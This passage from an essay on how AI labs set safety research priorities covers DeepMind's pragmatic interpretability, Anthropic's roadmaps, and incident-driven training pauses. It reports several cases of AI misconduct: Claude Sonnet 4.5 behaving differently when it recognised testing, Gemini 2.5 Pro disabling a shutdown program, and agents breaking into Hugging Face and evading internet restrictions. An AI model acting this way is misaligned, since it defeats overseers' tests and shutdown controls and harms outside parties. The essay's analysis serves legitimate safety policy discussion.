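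Later that year the team gave up its larger goal of fully understanding how a model works. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, presented the new approach in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025). The written version, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, gives several reasons. Progress on the old goal had been disappointing. New models also behaved in ways worth studying directly, such as recognising when someone was testing them. And the team thought there was a real chance of artificial general intelligence within two to five years, so it particularly valued work that would be useful in that time.

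Each project now needs a "North Star", which is a real safety goal, and a "proxy task", which researchers can measure today to see whether they are getting closer to that goal. One of the team's main examples comes from Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model's rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly dropped to zero because it had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that corresponded to this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, the misbehaviour returned at a rate of about 8%. A pair of contrasting prompts was enough to find the pattern, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

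DeepMind's researchers noticed a strong bias in their field, including in themselves, towards exciting and fancy techniques. In one project, they investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a program that would shut it down. They read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied. They got this useful safety result without using interpretability techniques to look inside the model.

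The team still allows projects that start from curiosity, but tries to drop a direction after two weeks if nothing promising appears. Suppose a third of ideas are sound, and a sound idea has a 20% chance of producing a first result in any week. A researcher who gives one idea eight weeks has about a 28% chance of a result. If she gives four ideas two weeks each, her chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.36/3)⁴ ≈ 40%,

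because a sound idea has a 36% chance of producing something within two weeks. But if an idea needs three weeks of preparation before it can produce anything, the two-week limit will always kill it.

Lindsey's team instead spent a month or two asking what a model's "Assistant" character was, without a definite goal, before it found a pattern in the model's internal numbers that seemed to represent that character. Lindsey thought that starting from a proxy task might have led nowhere. The DeepMind researchers agreed that this approach could work for a team with excellent taste and early access to new models, where there is still plenty to discover, but they doubted that most readers were in that position.

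A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that only catches models when they openly write "I should lie now" will do well on an easy test but miss real deception. If many teams then compete on that test, the field may seem to be making progress when it isn't.

Judging by the public evidence, the researchers made these choices themselves, but their new work is also closer to Google's main product. For example, they have searched records of Gemini 3 Pro's training for strange behaviour, and some of what they found went into the model's safety report. Google's leaders might have asked for much the same work, so an outsider who saw only the projects could easily think the leaders had chosen them.

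### Anthropic's portfolio and its dated goals

Anthropic planned for disagreement about how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. Its 2023 essay, *Core Views on AI Safety*, described a portfolio of research for three possible situations. If the problem is fairly easy, improved versions of existing methods may be enough. If it is difficult but solvable, researchers need a lot of new science. If it is practically impossible to solve, the most useful work is to gather convincing evidence of this, so that people stop before they build something dangerous.

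The leader of a technical safety group at Anthropic wrote in *The Checklist* (2024) that the group had "a pretty broad and long-term mandate". The essay gives the leader's personal view of what the company will need to achieve before AI becomes broadly superhuman, so a researcher was proposing goals to the company as well as working towards them.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a company goal in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025, a month after DeepMind's team had turned away from sparse autoencoders. He said Anthropic was aiming for interpretability that could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. Nanda, however, told the interviewer Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher may be able to detect a fault without understanding the whole model, as Lindsey's team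 did with Sonnet 4.5. For the reason Kitcher gave, the field benefits from having both approaches even if one lab's turns out to be wrong.

Progress toward Amodei's goal is hard to measure because nobody knows how many problems a model has. Researchers can plant faults and count how many they find, as they did in Anthropic's auditing game. But suppose they find 90 of 100 planted faults and 10 of the model's 50 natural ones. They have found two thirds of all the faults but only a fifth of the natural ones, and they can't calculate either figure because they don't know about the 40 natural faults they missed. There seems to be no published measure of how close Anthropic is to the goal.

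The company's newer goals are easier to check. Since February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the dangers of its models, has required it to publish a roadmap for safety. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* covers four areas:

- security, which means preventing theft or sabotage of its models;
- safeguards against dangerous uses;
- alignment;
- policy proposals for governments.

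In the policy, Anthropic asks for goals that are "ambitious, yet achievable". It hopes these goals will act as a "forcing function", with public deadlines making people finish work they might otherwise postpone.

One of Anthropic's goals was to have world-class internal red-teaming by 1 January 2027. Red-teaming means attacking your own system to find its weaknesses. Anthropic already paid outsiders who found ways around its safeguards, but it expected to face more sophisticated attackers. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives 6 October 2026 as the completion date, 87 days early, and the company took the goal off the roadmap on 19 October. Anthropic keeps a public archive of goals it has completed or substantially changed, so it can't quietly drop one. Superalignment also had a deadline, but Sutskever and Leike had promised only to share more of their roadmap later.

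Finishing early may mean that the deadline worked or that the goal was easier than it sounded. Anthropic also decides for itself whether it has met a goal. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the roadmap contains public goals rather than commitments, and that the company judges its own arguments. Red-teaming also suits a roadmap better than other safety work does, because it protects a product that Anthropic already sells and an engineer can tell when an attack has succeeded. A goal for aligning much more capable models would be a harder test of whether the roadmap protects work on distant problems.

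### When incidents set the priorities

In the summer of 2026, accidents forced labs to change their plans within days. During a cybersecurity evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. In September an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press instead linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites.

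Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in response to its own incidents. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

Only leaders could have made these changes so quickly. A researcher who thinks a training run is dangerous can refuse to work on it, but she can't stop everyone else from continuing. Pauses can also be expensive. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour, leaving them idle costs

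100,000 × 24 × $2 = $4.8 million a day.

The real cost may be lower, because the lab can use the chips for something else, or much higher if a rival releases its model first.

Incidents draw attention to faults that have already caused trouble. Anthropic moved engineers to where it saw an immediate need. As far as outsiders can tell, this did little for more speculative research. The 150 transfers show that leaders can move staff away from products, but they don't measure how much safety research Anthropic added, because some reliability and privacy work mainly keeps a service running or protects customers' data.

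OpenAI proposed a more lasting change in September, asking for safety cases before training runs continue. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. OpenAI's proposal would require them before deployment, during training, because agents can already do damage at that stage, as the Hugging Face attack had shown.

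A rule like this would give some safety researchers a strong claim on chips. In the example above, finishing the safety case a week sooner would save $33.6 million, so leaders would have good reason to lend the researchers 10,000 chips for that week, at a cost of about $3.4 million. They would have no such reason to help researchers whose questions weren't part of the case. Because each day of delay would cost millions of dollars, they might also press the people writing the safety case to accept weaker evidence.

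### Ways to protect neglected work

A lab could reserve compute for safety research. Superalignment's experience suggests that a useful promise must state the number of chip-hours, the type of chip, the schedule and the purpose. It should also let the team use the chips without asking the executives who control the ordinary budget. An auditor could easily check a promise of, say, 10 million hours a year on current chips until 2030, for research on models more capable than today's.

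The objection to reserving chips for a safety team is that the team may waste them. If 25 people in a lab of 500 researchers get a fifth of the chips, each has nearly five times as much compute as a colleague elsewhere in the lab. The team may use some of it on weak ideas while better safety projects in other teams wait. The lab could reduce the waste by letting the team lend out unused chips and reclaim them later, much as Google Brain's researchers pooled their credits. But executives would have to return the chips when the team needed them, even during a large training run.

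Such a promise might be easier to enforce if safety research had an independent leader who reported to the board instead of the head of research, so that nobody could cut her budget because she had delayed a launch. But a senior title may not secure resources or influence. Sutskever was a board member, a co-founder and the chief scientist, yet his team reportedly had trouble getting chips, and he lost his influence after one failed attempt to remove the chief executive. A board can also change. Campbell testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return worried her because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience.

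Another drawback of independence is that a safety leader outside the research organisation depends on its researchers for information, and they may tell her less if they expect her to stop their projects. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts this when their interests differ enough from hers. Someone inside the organisation may learn about a problem sooner but find it harder to object.

Outside funders can pay for research that no lab wants to do. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI argued that labs are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, and that outsiders can pursue independent and conceptual approaches. Such funding suits a mathematician who needs a salary and time to think. It could also suit someone who wants to repeat a published experiment,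 if she can run it on a model that anyone can download.

Money alone won't be enough for problems that need the newest models. At $2 per chip-hour, $7.5 million would rent about 430 chips for a year, with nothing left for salaries. That sum is less than 0.1% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2025. Even a much richer fund couldn't buy access to an unreleased model if its developer refused. Funders may also misjudge what labs will neglect, as Delaney and colleagues did with model organisms. A funder could ask labs about their plans first, but a lab that wants someone else to pay has a reason to understate its interest.

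Published roadmaps cost less than any of these, and they let outsiders compare a lab's plans with its results. Researchers inside the lab can also point to a public goal when they ask for chips. However, a lab that expects criticism for missing its goals has a reason to choose easy ones. If it picks ten goals with a 90% chance of success each, it can expect to reach about nine. If it picks ten harder goals with a 30% chance each, it can expect to reach about three and will look much worse, even if those three matter more.

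A public goal can also keep researchers on the wrong problem. Suppose DeepMind's interpretability team had promised in 2024 to halve the error of its sparse autoencoders within a year. It might have met that goal without learning that a much simpler probe detected harmful requests better. Anthropic's policy of recording changes to its goals partly addresses this problem, because researchers can publicly revise a goal when they learn it was a poor one. Outsiders still have to judge whether the lab changed the goal because of new evidence or because it was about to miss the deadline.
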